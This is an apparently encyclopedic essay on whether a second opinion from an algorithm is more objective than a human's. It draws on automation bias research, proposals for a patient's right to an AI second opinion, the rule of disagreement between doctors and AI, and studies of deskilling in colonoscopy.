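# Whether a second opinion from an algorithm is more objective than one from a human, given automation bias

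## What a second opinion is and what would make it objective

A second opinion is a further assessment of a case that a person or system has already judged. Patients have long asked for one when they doubt a serious diagnosis. Algorithms now make many of the judgments that people want reviewed, such as classifying medical scans, scoring families and defendants for risk, and matching faces against photographs on file. A second opinion on one of these judgments could come from a person or another algorithm, and one argument favours the algorithm.

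A human who reviews an algorithm's answer tends to be influenced by it. A separate algorithm that receives only the facts of the case can't be influenced by the first answer, so its opinion is more objective than the human's.

### Second opinions, appeals and routine checks

In *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, the bioethicists Ploug and Holm (2023) define a second opinion as an independent assessment, uninfluenced by the views of the treating physician and their team. They propose that another AI system could provide one for patients. The definition also applies in other fields. The first opinion is the judgment under review, whether an algorithm or a person gave it, and the second opinion is a fresh assessment of the same case.

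A second opinion differs from an appeal, which asks a person or body with authority over the decision to change it. Whoever hears an appeal normally starts from the decision and the reasons for it. A second opinion has no authority over the first, so if the two disagree, someone still has to settle the matter, a step called arbitration.

Asking the same source to think again is also a poor substitute. Ploug and Holm allow that a physician can reconsider a case and avoid repeating a mistake, though this stretches their own definition, since a doctor can hardly escape the influence of their earlier view. They rule out such reconsideration for a "locked" AI model, one that no longer changes with use, because the same input always produces the same output.

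A user who routinely checks a tool's output produces a single opinion with help. For example, a radiologist may read a scan with the software's marks on the screen, accepting some and rejecting others. Most of the early research on automation bias concerned people in roughly this position, which affects how far its findings apply to second opinions.

### Automation bias and its neighbours

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It can lead to errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice, as when a doctor confirms a false cancer alarm because the software raised it. It can also lead to errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a doctor overlooks a tumour that the software left unmarked.

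The term "automation bias" comes from aviation. In the 1990s, psychologists working with NASA studied how pilots' vigilance changed as computers took over more of the cockpit. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of "glass cockpits", in which computer displays replace most of the dials, in simulated flights that gave them chances to make both kinds of error. They described the bias as a mental shortcut in which people rely on automated cues instead of looking for information and thinking it through.

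*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this line of work, describes a simpler experiment with 80 undergraduates. Each student flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes, using a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. One group had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told them that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and other instruments were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid gave no prompt for six, and for another six it gave a directive that the instruments contradicted.

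Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unprompted events, compared with 0.18 for students without an aid. Students followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong directives, and only one student followed none.

The group with the aid still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses in 100 against 84 for the group without it, so the aid was worth having despite the errors it induced. The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it was right about 82 per cent of the time when the true figure was 94, yet they followed its bad directives. Modest trust in a machine therefore seems to offer little protection against its errors. However, these students were using the aid while several tasks competed for their attention, not reviewing a finished judgment. It is reasonable to guess that a second reviewer will behave the same way, but that is an inference from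 a different job.

Skitka also distinguished two explanations for errors of commission. People may act on the machine's advice without looking further, or they may look, see the contrary evidence and discount it. For second opinions, a rule that makes reviewers examine the case afresh could help if they are failing to look. If they look but discount what they find, it is safer to withhold the machine's answer until they have committed to their own.

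*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and proposed a single model for automation bias and complacency, which researchers had mostly studied separately. The paper concludes from this evidence that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for an operator's attention. Experts show it as well as novices, and simple practice does not cure it.

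Researchers have never fully agreed on what "automation bias" means. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues connect it with incorrect advice and treat missing advice separately. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) define it broadly as over-reliance on an automated system. The older definition, which includes both kinds of error, suits second opinions best because a reviewer can fail in either way.

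Anchoring happens when an answer someone has already seen influences their later judgment, whatever the source of that answer. A doctor who reads a colleague's diagnosis of pneumonia may anchor on it just as another doctor anchors on a software reading. To the extent that reviewers are influenced by having seen an answer, the effect has little to do with automation, and a human second opinion on a human diagnosis has the same weakness.

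Algorithm aversion, the tendency to give a machine's advice less weight than equally good human advice, has the opposite effect. Professionals have long resisted formulas in a similar way. In *Algorists Dream of Objectivity*, the historian of science Galison describes a 1996 review in which two psychologists examined 136 studies that compared formulas with expert judgment. The formula did as well or better in 128 of them, and the psychologists listed seventeen bad justifications for still preferring the expert. This resistance is broader than algorithm aversion in the strict sense, but it is a reason not to assume that every human reviewer will defer to the algorithm. Some will reject a correct output because a machine produced it, so the tendency of a given group of reviewers needs to be measured.

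### Three meanings of "objective"

The argument's conclusion depends on what "objective" means, and philosophers have found the word hard to define. Douglas (2004), in *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity*, distinguishes eight senses of it and argues that none reduces to another. In every sense, to call a result objective is to tell others that they should trust it too, but the reasons for that trust differ. Three possible reasons matter most for second opinions.

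A second opinion is **independent** if the reviewer reaches it without any influence from the first. The closest of Douglas's senses of objectivity is convergent objectivity, where confidence in a result grows because several methods arrive at it. For example, a birdwatcher might identify a species by its colouring and again by its song. Douglas adds that the methods must be independent of each other, because a shared source of error would also make them agree. She also cautions that agreement among observers cannot rule out a group illusion.

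One sense of objectivity is freedom from systematic errors, which, unlike random ones, recur in the same direction or on the same kind of case. Koskinen's *Defending a Risk Account of Scientific Objectivity* (2018) gives the most useful account of this sense. On her view, we call something objective when we rely on it believing that someone has averted the important epistemic risks (roughly, chances of getting things wrong) that arise from our imperfections as knowers. Burch and Furman (2019) have since adapted the account to law.

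On the risk account, a claim that one opinion is "more objective" than another is incomplete until it specifies the risk. Hiding the first answer from a reviewer addresses anchoring and automation bias, but not flaws in the data from which the reviewer, human or machine, learned the task. In a later article, Koskinen argues that methods for screening out the quirks of individuals are ineffective against collective bias, a skewed view that everyone in a research community shares, possibly without noticing. Replacing one reviewer with another from the same community does not remove such a bias. She also stresses that objectivity comes in degrees and never amounts to certainty, since the remedy may fail or there may be a danger that nobody has identified.

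A second opinion could be objective in the sense of **uniformity**, meaning that the reviewer handles every case in the same way, whoever is being judged. Uniformity is much of the appeal of machines, but that appeal is older than computing. Daston and Galison (2007), in *Objectivity*, trace the ideal of objectivity to the sciences of the mid-nineteenth century, using the atlases of images from which practitioners learned what to look for. Earlier atlas makers had corrected a specimen's imperfections to show the ideal type. Their successors tried to keep interpretation out of the picture, an ideal that historians call mechanical objectivity. Galison says some of them reproduced the discoloration at the edge of a microscope image even though they knew the lens had caused it, so following the procedure faithfully made the picture inaccurate. By the 1930s, he adds, trained observers were sorting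 the spectra of stars more accurately and consistently than any purely rule-following method could.

Douglas also describes a related sense, procedural objectivity, which a process has when it gives the same result regardless of who carries it out. Her example is a multiple-choice test, where any grader using the key will arrive at the same score. This uniformity across the people who carry out a procedure is easy to confuse with fairness across the people it is applied to. A fixed algorithm will give one patient's scan the same reading in two hospitals, but it may still work worse for one group of patients than for another. Douglas points out that the choice of inputs and thresholds also builds values into a rigid procedure.

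An invented case shows that independence, consistency and freedom from systematic error don't always occur together. A clinic's software has labelled a mole harmless. A second program, which has no access to that label, refers every mole wider than six millimetres to a specialist and clears the rest. It is independent of the first opinion and applies the same rule to every patient, but it makes a systematic error by clearing every small melanoma. A fair coin toss would also be independent and would favour neither answer, but it would be useless as a diagnosis.

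Accuracy is a separate matter, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the first algorithm is right in 950 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases. A reviewer who always copies it is also right in 950 but catches none of the 50 errors. All 50 become false confirmations, meaning second opinions that agree with a wrong first opinion. Another reviewer never sees the first answer and is right only 80 per cent of the time, with mistakes unrelated to the algorithm's. This reviewer catches 40 of the 50 errors and wrongly disputes 190 correct answers. An arbitrator then has 230 disagreements to settle, and the first opinion was wrong in 40 of them.

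So the less accurate reviewer is the only one who can expose a mistake, but this requires a lot of arbitration. The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated. If the second reviewer tends to go wrong on the same cases as the first (a shared error), the 40 shrinks, even if the second reviewer is independent in the sense of not having seen the first reviewer's answer.

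### Who reviews, and what the reviewer has seen

A second opinion can come from a human or a machine. Either reviewer can be blind (judging the case without seeing the first opinion) or exposed (seeing the first opinion before judging), which gives four combinations.

| | Blind to the first opinion | Exposed to the first opinion |
|---|---|---|
| **Human** | A radiologist reads a scan while the software's reading stays hidden | A caseworker sees a risk score and then decides whether to act on it |
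| **Machine** | A separately built program processes the same scan and nothing else | A language model receives the case together with the first answer and a request to check it |

An algorithm can be exposed to the first opinion just as a human can, though this is easy to forget. Someone may paste the opinion into the request, or it may arrive indirectly, for example in case notes that a doctor wrote after reading the first result. Exposure can also be partial, as when a reviewer knows only that a patient has asked for a second opinion, and so knows that somebody doubts the first.

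The argument at the head of this section compares a human who has seen the answer (top right of the table) with a machine that has not (bottom left). If the machine turns out to be less distorted, this comparison cannot show whether that is because it is a machine or because nobody showed it the answer. The effect of exposure can be measured by comparing blind humans with exposed humans, and blind machines with exposed ones, while measuring the effect of the kind of reviewer requires humans and machines that have seen the same material.

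If seeing the first answer causes most of the drift toward it, a hospital or an agency could hide that answer from its human reviewers and would not need a second algorithm for that purpose. But a blind reviewer has to work through the whole case again without whatever the first opinion got right, and Skitka's students did better overall with a fallible aid than with none.

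## The proposal for a patient's right to a second opinion from another AI system

Ploug and Holm's article appeared online in 2022 and in print in 2023, while the European Union was still debating its AI Act. The draft law sorted AI systems by risk and required the developers of high-risk systems to manage those risks. Ploug and Holm thought such rules could reduce the number of wrong diagnoses across a population but gave an individual patient no means of acting on a diagnosis that looked wrong. They proposed a right to a second opinion, and argued that another AI system could supply it.

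The proposal supports calling a second algorithm more "objective" only in the sense of being independent, since its proponents expect every AI system to make some errors and have some biases.

### The case for the right

The argument has five premises:

1. People have a right to protect themselves effectively against harm.
2. AI will inevitably harm some people through inaccurate or biased decisions.
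3. Other rights, such as informed consent or refusing AI altogether, protect patients less effectively against that harm.
4. A second opinion protects them effectively against some of it.
5. There are no compelling reasons against introducing the right.

To support premise 2, they point out that perfect accuracy would require a model that accounted for every relevant factor, vast amounts of accurate training data and complete data on each patient. Their example of bias is a widely used algorithm that selected patients for extra care. Correcting its racial bias would have raised the share of Black patients receiving that care from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

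Premise 3 compares the new right with a patient's right to insist on a purely human diagnosis, which Ploug and Holm had defended in 2020. A patient who refuses AI avoids the consequences of a bad output but does not correct it, and loses whatever the system does well. As the systems improve, more patients will be tempted to give up their right to refuse. A patient who asks for a second opinion keeps the benefits of AI and can still challenge its answer. The new right would be a positive right, meaning health services would have a duty to make second opinions available.

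Premise 4 needs more support than it gets. Patients typically seek a second opinion when a lot is at stake and they have some reason for doubt, but a patient whom an AI system has wrongly declared healthy may have no reason to doubt it. Ploug and Holm would give patients information about the system's data, possible biases and performance, and about how work is divided between the system and staff. That would help, but they do not set out a procedure for deciding between conflicting AI diagnoses. If a doctor can explain neither diagnosis, the patient knows that at least one is wrong but cannot tell which.

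Doctors also make mistakes, but the right is limited to AI partly because doctors can give reasons for a diagnosis and adapt them to the patient, while many AI models cannot. Ploug and Holm still think patients should be able to choose an AI diagnosis that no doctor can reconstruct, if it is likely to be better. They present this option as a complement to Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, which protects people from purely automated decisions. They therefore reject the common view that AI should only support or check a doctor's own judgment. Kempt and Nagel have proposed a detailed rule for that arrangement.

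A treating doctor who relies on a diagnostic tool is not an independent check on it, so the patient may be getting one opinion from what looks like two sources. The evidence on automation bias fits this claim well, because the doctor has seen the tool's output.

### Why a fixed model cannot check itself

The argument from systematic errors builds on the point that a locked model gives the same diagnosis each time it is run on the same data, so rerunning it after a wrong diagnosis only produces a false confirmation. A model that keeps learning might eventually give a different diagnosis, but the time between a first and second opinion is usually too short for that. Ploug and Holm add that it would be worrying if a system gave two different diagnoses from the same data within a short time. They conclude that an AI second opinion has to come from a model "substantially independent" of the first.

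"Systematic" here means that an error recurs on the same input, not that errors lean in one direction across many patients. A model whose mistakes fell on patients at random would still make systematic errors in this sense.

The argument rules out using the same model as its own reviewer. It does not show that a different model would catch the error, because separately built systems can share errors, and how often they do has to be measured. Ploug and Holm recognise this difficulty. They say that whether an AI second opinion is acceptable depends on independence, but they leave the question of what makes two systems independent to future research.

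The argument also does not favour a machine over a physician, since a physician is a different source too. In current practice, as Ploug and Holm describe it, a second doctor may examine the patient or order new tests. The doctor can therefore replace a poor scan as well as a poor reading of it, which is an advantage over a second AI system that receives only the original scan and must work with any faults in it.

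### Why the opinion need not come from a physician

Ploug and Holm argue for the right and then give reasons why an AI system might satisfy it. AI may come to outperform physicians, though this was a forecast, since the two performed about equally in the studies they cite from fields such as medical imaging. As AI spreads through health care, automation bias and loss of skill may make independent physicians harder to find. Second opinions also take up doctors' time, while competition between AI developers could make an AI opinion affordable.

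Patients can normally get a second opinion only on treatment that is not urgent, because another doctor needs time to study the case. Yet time pressure makes automation bias more likely, so a check on the tool would be especially useful in emergencies.

They also see reasons to prefer a physician, since physicians can explain a diagnosis and patients may trust them more. For now, they propose letting patients choose, though they add that future evidence might justify offering only an AI opinion.

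Surveys and interviews suggest that a lack of trust in AI will be an obstacle. In *Patient perspectives on the use of artificial intelligence in prostate cancer diagnosis*, 91 per cent of respondents wanted a radiologist to review a computer's diagnosis, and 79 per cent wanted a computer's second opinion after a radiologist's diagnosis. While 96 per cent trusted a radiologist's evaluation, 52 per cent trusted a computer program's. Focus group participants in *Patients’ Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics* also considered an independent medical assessment important for trusting an AI diagnosis.

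Some patients don't think a machine can give a second opinion. One man interviewed for *Ethical use of artificial intelligence to prevent sudden cardiac death* compared AI advice about an implanted defibrillator to a reading from a heart monitor. He saw it as more data for the cardiologist, and thought a second opinion required another person to look at that data. Ploug and Holm's definition requires only independence, so they can reply that he wants more than a second opinion, namely someone to take responsibility. This doesn't settle which reviewer is more accurate, but the right will protect few patients if they distrust it.

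The proposal has since become part of a wider set of patient rights. Holm (2024), in slides for a talk, lists the second opinion beside a right to contest AI decisions and a right to "human only" care. In 2025, Ploug, Holm and three co-authors published a commentary, which the Royal Society of Medicine summarizes in *The need for patient rights in AI-driven healthcare*. Besides the second opinion, they want patients to have rights to receive an explanation, to give or withdraw consent, and to refuse the use of public data to diagnose or screen them without permission. The summary does not specify who or what should give the second opinion. *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation* describes a proposed EU charter of digital patients' rights that puts more weight on people by including a right to meaningful human contact.

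### If the second physician is blind

The weak point in Ploug and Holm's argument is the step from automation bias to a second AI system. The studies they cite concern doctors who could see a tool's output, such as readers of mammograms with incorrect computer marks and electrocardiograms with automated diagnoses. These doctors resemble the treating physician, but a second physician, by their definition, gives an assessment that the first team's views have not influenced.

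If the second physician has seen the AI's diagnosis and is swayed by it, the patient has not received a second opinion in the proposal's sense. If the physician has not seen it, they cannot defer to it, so automation bias gives no reason to prefer a machine.

Second physicians are often not blind to the first diagnosis, because they study the patient's notes, which may well contain it. Seeing it can influence them even when no AI is involved. Advisory Board (2022), a health-care research firm, reported on an experiment in which 149 pathologists read skin biopsies from 90 patients without knowing any earlier diagnosis. More than a year later they read the same biopsies again, this time with a prior diagnosis, which often swayed them. Vashitz, Pliskin and colleagues (2012), in *Do First Opinions Affect Second Opinions?*, gave orthopaedic surgeons and neurologists eight hypothetical cases and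 told some of them about another doctor's opinion. The researchers concluded that earlier opinions may affect physicians' judgments in some cases and not in others.

These findings are a reason to keep the first diagnosis out of the second physician's file. An AI system that received the same notes would also be exposed to that diagnosis, so the findings don't justify replacing the physician with one.

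Blinding also removes a social pressure from the physician. Allan Tucker, a computer scientist at Brunel University of London, points out that an expert who overrules an AI system and turns out to be wrong has to defend that choice, so agreeing can seem safer. A physician who hasn't seen the AI system's opinion can't overrule it, so the pressure shifts to whoever arbitrates.

Human reviewers can also be chosen because they are likely to disagree with the AI. *Doubting AI Predictions* (2022) describes a method that uses experts' past assessments to find a second reviewer whose own assessment is likely to differ from the AI's prediction. This could bring out objections that a randomly chosen colleague would miss. But because the AI's prediction determines who the reviewer is, the reviewer's disagreement is weaker evidence of an error than a randomly chosen reviewer's would be, even if the reviewer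 never sees the prediction.

The arguments from cost, speed and expected accuracy still stand if the alternative is a physician who has not seen the first system's answer. They may justify using a second AI system, but the claim that a human reviewer would be drawn towards the first answer does not. Loss of skill is a better objection to using the physician, since it could affect a doctor who never sees the output.

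### Do doctors lose the skill to judge unaided?

Ploug and Holm had little direct evidence on this. They describe a study in which primary care physicians experienced a loss of clinical knowledge, stereotyped patients more and felt less confident in their decisions after electronic medical records were introduced. The study did not involve diagnostic AI, and its outcomes were doctors' experiences rather than their error rates.

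More relevant evidence came in 2025 from colonoscopy, in which a doctor (an endoscopist) inspects the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can develop into cancer. The share of examinations in which an endoscopist finds at least one adenoma is a standard measure of performance, and a higher share is associated with better cancer prevention.

In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspected polyps on the screen, then switched it on or off according to the date of the examination. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared unaided examinations from roughly the three months before the software arrived with unaided examinations from the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the software arrived, to give doctors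 time to get used to it. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

They found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 per cent) before the software arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) afterwards. The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained statistically significant after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

However, this was a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The two centres with the highest initial detection rates also had the largest falls, which could partly be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary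 ones. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after). Budzyń and two co-authors call the study hypothesis-generating in their reply to letters about it.

The cause is uncertain too. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that regular use of AI left doctors less motivated and focused without it. Tucker called the result automation bias, although the software was off in these examinations and gave no advice to follow. In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish automation bias from "skill reallocation", in which people practise a task less because a tool reliably does it. They recommend regular work with the AI off to preserve unaided skills.

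*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. Mori also co-wrote the Polish study. The trial counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, so only changes within a row of the table are directly comparable.

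| Percentage of examinations with a finding | Before AI | AI on | AI off, but in use for other patients | After AI removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, experienced doctors | 28.4 | 25.3 | 22.4 | – |
| Pedersen and colleagues, experienced doctors | 28.3 | 26.7 | – | 27.2 |
| Pedersen and colleagues, inexperienced doctors | 31.9 | 39.5 | – | 36.3 |

Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last phases in either group. They suggest that any loss of skill may occur while doctors still use AI for other patients and fade once it is removed. Their trial cannot exclude a modest lasting effect, because three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and trainees may improve over two years for reasons unrelated to AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, cites the Polish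 study as the only direct evidence of clinical deskilling found in its search.

A second physician who uses AI every day and sets it aside for one patient would be in much the same position as the Polish doctors, so the lack of a lasting effect in Norway is only partly reassuring. But loss of skill, unlike a pull towards the first answer, would make the second opinion less accurate without making it less independent. In the earlier invented example, the first algorithm makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, and a blind reviewer with unrelated mistakes is right 80 per cent of the time. If loss of skill cut that to 74 per cent, the reviewer would catch 37 of the errors instead of 40, and wrongly dispute 247 correct answers instead of 190.

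Loss of skill would threaten independence if doctors became worst at spotting the very things the software misses. Neither colonoscopy study tested that.

### If the second physician also uses AI

The best reply available to Ploug and Holm may be that physicians who work without AI will become hard to find. Second opinions tend to concern difficult cases, and some doctors already turn to AI for those. In *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, an interview study on melanoma detection, a few highly experienced clinicians described consulting AI when they were still unsure after applying their own judgment, and compared it to asking a colleague.

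If a second physician has not seen the first diagnosis but runs the same scan through the same locked product, the argument from systematic errors implies that the product will return the same answer. The physician is then exposed to the first opinion without knowing it and may mistake the output for new evidence.

A hospital could prevent this by recording which product made the first diagnosis and barring the second physician from using it, or by requiring the physician to commit to an opinion before consulting any AI. The second rule also guards against automation bias from a different product. If the physician consults a different product before forming an opinion, the patient is relying partly on a second AI system, and the value of the opinion depends on how often the two products fail on the same cases.

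## The rule that a doctor may proceed when the machine agrees

Ploug and Holm ask who should check a machine's diagnosis, while Kempt and Nagel (2022), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, consider a machine that checks a doctor's. The doctor studies the evidence and reaches a diagnosis before an AI system gives a second opinion. Under Kempt and Nagel's "rule of disagreement", the doctor may proceed if the two diagnoses match, but another physician has to give an opinion if they conflict.

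Judging the case before seeing the system's answer protects the doctor from automation bias. If the system receives only the evidence, the doctor's answer can't influence it, but a language model loses that protection if someone includes the answer in the request. Kempt and Nagel defend the rule on other grounds. They want a second physician when the doctor and the system disagree because a physician can give reasons and bear responsibility.

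### Reasons and responsibility

Kempt and Nagel use "second opinion" broadly, for opinions that a patient requests, that a doctor seeks from a colleague, or that an institution requires, as in German breast screening. They treat the two doctors as peers, experts of equal standing who judge the same evidence. On the "equal weight" view in philosophy, a peer's opinion counts as much as one's own, so a doctor should become less confident on learning that a peer disagrees. The doctor in charge then has to justify the final diagnosis. The two doctors can work towards a justification by exchanging reasons, and may find that one of them overlooked something or that they need another test.

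A doctor cannot resolve a disagreement with an AI system by discussing it, because the system does not respond to medical arguments. Adjusting its settings until the output looked sensible would only make it repeat the doctor's own view. Some tools list the features that most influenced an output, but the doctor has to interpret that list medically. Kempt and Nagel therefore regard such explanations as additional evidence that falls short of a peer's reasoning.

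They compare the system to a colleague who gives a conflicting diagnosis and dies before the two doctors can discuss it. They argue that even if the colleague had an excellent record, the doctor in charge could not simply adopt that diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer bear responsibility for it.

The colleague's death does not make the diagnosis any less accurate or independent, so it is still equally good evidence. But the doctor has lost answerability, because no one can now give the reasons for that opinion and take responsibility for it.

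One objection is that doctors should follow a system anyway if it has a better record than the average physician. Medicine already accepts drugs that are poorly understood, and relies on compensation rules when they cause harm. Kempt and Nagel reply that siding with the more accurate party decides a disagreement without resolving it. They add that if the doctor in charge does not make the diagnosis, nobody can be responsible for a mistake in it.

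They accept that the rule has drawbacks. It saves less time than full automation, since a doctor still has to make the first diagnosis. It is also useless where there are no doctors. They would set it aside in those places because the need for care matters more.

Doctors may also rely on the system too much. In the blog post *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, Kempt and Nagel warn that a doctor might consult the system first and work backwards to a diagnosis that fits. They suggest either appealing to professional ethics or making the system "merely reactive", which presumably means it would give no output until the doctor had entered a diagnosis. The reactive system looks much safer, because automation bias can affect conscientious doctors too.

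The rule does not specify what the second physician should see. A physician who learns the first doctor's answer and the machine's before looking at the case could be drawn to either. The second physician could instead record an opinion before discussing the case, which would keep that opinion independent and still allow an exchange of reasons.

### Does agreement need a justification too?

Under this rule, a doctor needs no further justification once the machine agrees. Jongsma and Sand (2022) argue in *Agree to disagree* that agreement needs justifying as much as disagreement does. A doctor who asks for a second opinion already has some doubt about the case, and a matching answer does not explain why that doubt was unfounded. Two doctors may also reach the same conclusion for different reasons, or by coincidence. They can find out whether this has happened by comparing their reasons, which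 also lets each test the other's expertise.

An opaque AI system cannot take part in that comparison, whether or not it agrees with the doctor. Jongsma and Sand therefore argue that if a doctor needs a second physician when the machine disagrees, the doctor also needs one when it agrees. Every case would then need two doctors and a machine, and diagnosis would take longer than before. They present this as a reason to reject the rule. They suggest, among other measures, making systems more interpretable and training doctors to monitor a system's accuracy and the quality of its data.

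Jongsma and Sand concede that agreement may justify more confidence in general. How much more depends on how often the doctor and the system make the same errors. Suppose each is right in 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases.

| | Unrelated mistakes | System shares 60 of the doctor's 100 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Cases on which they agree | 820 | 920 |
| Agreed cases that are wrong | 10 (1.2 per cent) | 60 (6.5 per cent) |
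| Cases that go to a second physician | 180 | 80 |

In both versions, an agreed diagnosis is safer than the doctor's diagnosis alone, which is wrong 10 per cent of the time. This supports treating agreement and disagreement differently, so Jongsma and Sand's demand for equal treatment is too strict if the aim is to reduce errors. But as the doctor and the system share more errors, the rule looks more efficient because fewer cases go to a second physician, while more mistakes pass as confirmed diagnoses. A doctor cannot tell from a single case which version applies.

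### Three ways to end up with the wrong diagnosis

Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues argue in *AI and XAI Second Opinion* (2025) that the deciding issue in this dispute is how often a machine confirms a doctor's mistake. Rosenbacke's doctoral thesis, *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), describes three kinds of error that can occur when a doctor makes a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. The table illustrates them with an invented chest X-ray.

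| Error | What goes wrong | Example | Under the rule of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| True conflict | The doctor is wrong and rejects correct advice | The patient has pneumonia. The doctor sees clear lungs and dismisses the software's warning | Another physician gives an opinion |
| False conflict | The doctor is right but gives way to wrong advice | The lungs are clear. The software reports pneumonia and the doctor changes the diagnosis | Another physician gives an opinion |
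| False confirmation | The doctor and the system are both wrong | The patient has pneumonia. The doctor and the software both report clear lungs | The doctor proceeds |

The rule therefore guards against the first two errors but not the third. If second physicians settled every conflict correctly, all the remaining mistakes would be false confirmations.

False confirmation is also the hardest error to notice. The two conflict errors begin with a disagreement, which gives the doctor a reason to look again and the hospital something to investigate. A false confirmation looks the same in the records as a correct one. It may be discovered only when a later test contradicts the diagnosis or the patient gets worse. Until then, it can make the doctor more confident in both the diagnosis and the system.

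Rosenbacke tested the framework on eleven physicians who diagnosed recurrent ear infections in children. The physicians first made a diagnosis unaided, then could revise it after seeing an AI diagnosis, and again after seeing one with an explanation. They made 330 diagnoses in all and explained their reasoning aloud. AI improved their overall performance slightly, but more than two-thirds of all errors occurred when the AI agreed with a mistaken physician. In those cases the physicians seemed to trust the AI blindly and did not look for more information.

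That figure is a share of the doctors' errors rather than of all their diagnoses, and it comes from very few doctors. The doctors made these mistakes before seeing the AI's output, so the AI did not cause them. The harm is that its agreement gave them misplaced confidence, which they would not have had without a second opinion. They also missed the chance to correct the diagnosis that they would have had if someone else had reviewed it and spotted the mistake.

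The thesis also reanalyses 4,512 melanoma diagnoses by 109 clinicians. With AI, they made fewer true conflict errors, but a rise in false conflict errors offset most of that gain, particularly among the most experienced. The rule might reduce false conflict errors, because a doctor who disagreed with the system would have a colleague to consult before giving way. The reanalysis also found a large proportion of false confirmations, where the clinician and the system agreed on a wrong diagnosis, and the rule would have allowed the clinician to proceed.

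Rosenbacke and his co-authors recommend that doctors decide before consulting the AI and examine its explanations critically, and that hospitals use prompts to make them more aware of false confirmation. Deciding first prevents the system from leading a doctor into a mistake, but it cannot reveal a mistake that both make separately. Rosenbacke also suggests replacing yes-or-no questions with more complex diagnoses. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match, but a doctor and a system choosing among ten diseases may pick different wrong ones. They would then disagree, and the rule would bring in another physician.

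A hospital could also send a random sample of agreed cases to a physician who sees neither answer. In the second version of the earlier example, a sample of 92 of the 920 agreed cases would contain about six errors on average. This would show how common false confirmation was without requiring a second physician for every patient.

### Should the doctor be the second reader?

Wadden (2024), in *Naming and Diffusing the Understanding Objection in Healthcare Artificial Intelligence*, argues for the opposite order, with the AI going first and a clinician checking it. Wadden worries that institutions will defer to a machine that checks doctors. A doctor who departs from its answer could face accusations of malpractice, and a hospital might protect itself by pressing staff to follow the machine. This would be defensive medicine, in which clinicians act to protect themselves rather than the patient.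 If the clinician checks the AI instead, Wadden argues, the clinician has the final say and can justify a disagreement by citing both readings.

However, the second reader in this proposal examines the image with the first reader's notes as a guide, and so is an exposed reviewer. Automation bias is most likely in this situation, which Kempt and Nagel want to prevent. Wadden asks clinicians to question the AI's recommendations even when they agree, but Skitka's students followed most of their aid's bad directives despite a warning.

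Changing the order of the readings may not reduce institutional pressure much either, because a doctor who overrules a correct cancer warning has to defend that choice whichever came first.

A doctor who records a diagnosis before seeing the AI's output can still make the final decision. This would preserve the human authority that Wadden wants and that legal duties of human review are also meant to secure.

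### When the disagreement is about treatment

In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) question whether every disagreement needs resolving. They describe a 75-year-old patient who arrives at an emergency department with sudden breathlessness, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. A scan shows a small pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in an artery of the lung. The patient also has chronic kidney disease and a history of bleeding in the gut, both of which make blood thinners riskier.

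An imaginary AI system called PE-TER, which performs about as well as clinicians, recommends a full dose of blood thinners. Dr. Parker, an experienced doctor, prefers close monitoring without drugs. Clinical guidelines do not settle the question.

Dr. Parker and the machine agree that there is a clot, so the rule of disagreement would not apply as Kempt and Nagel worded it, for diagnoses. Pozzi and colleagues consider extending the rule to treatment and find two problems. An embolism has to be treated promptly, and finding another physician takes time. That physician might also recommend a third option, such as a clot-dissolving drug, and leave Dr. Parker with more disagreement than before.

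They distinguish disagreements by their source:

- **Evidence.** PE-TER compares the patient's data with those of similar patients, while Dr. Parker can see that the patient is stable and hear about bad experiences with blood thinners.
- **Weight.** Both may know about the earlier bleeding but differ on how much it should count against treatment.
- **Values.** Both recommendations may be cautious, with PE-TER's guarding against the clot and Dr. Parker's against a bleed.

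Dr. Parker might choose a short course of blood thinners, which takes account of PE-TER's output without following it. Pozzi and colleagues think disagreement can improve decisions in this way by revealing uncertainty, and they advise against using one standard procedure for every case.

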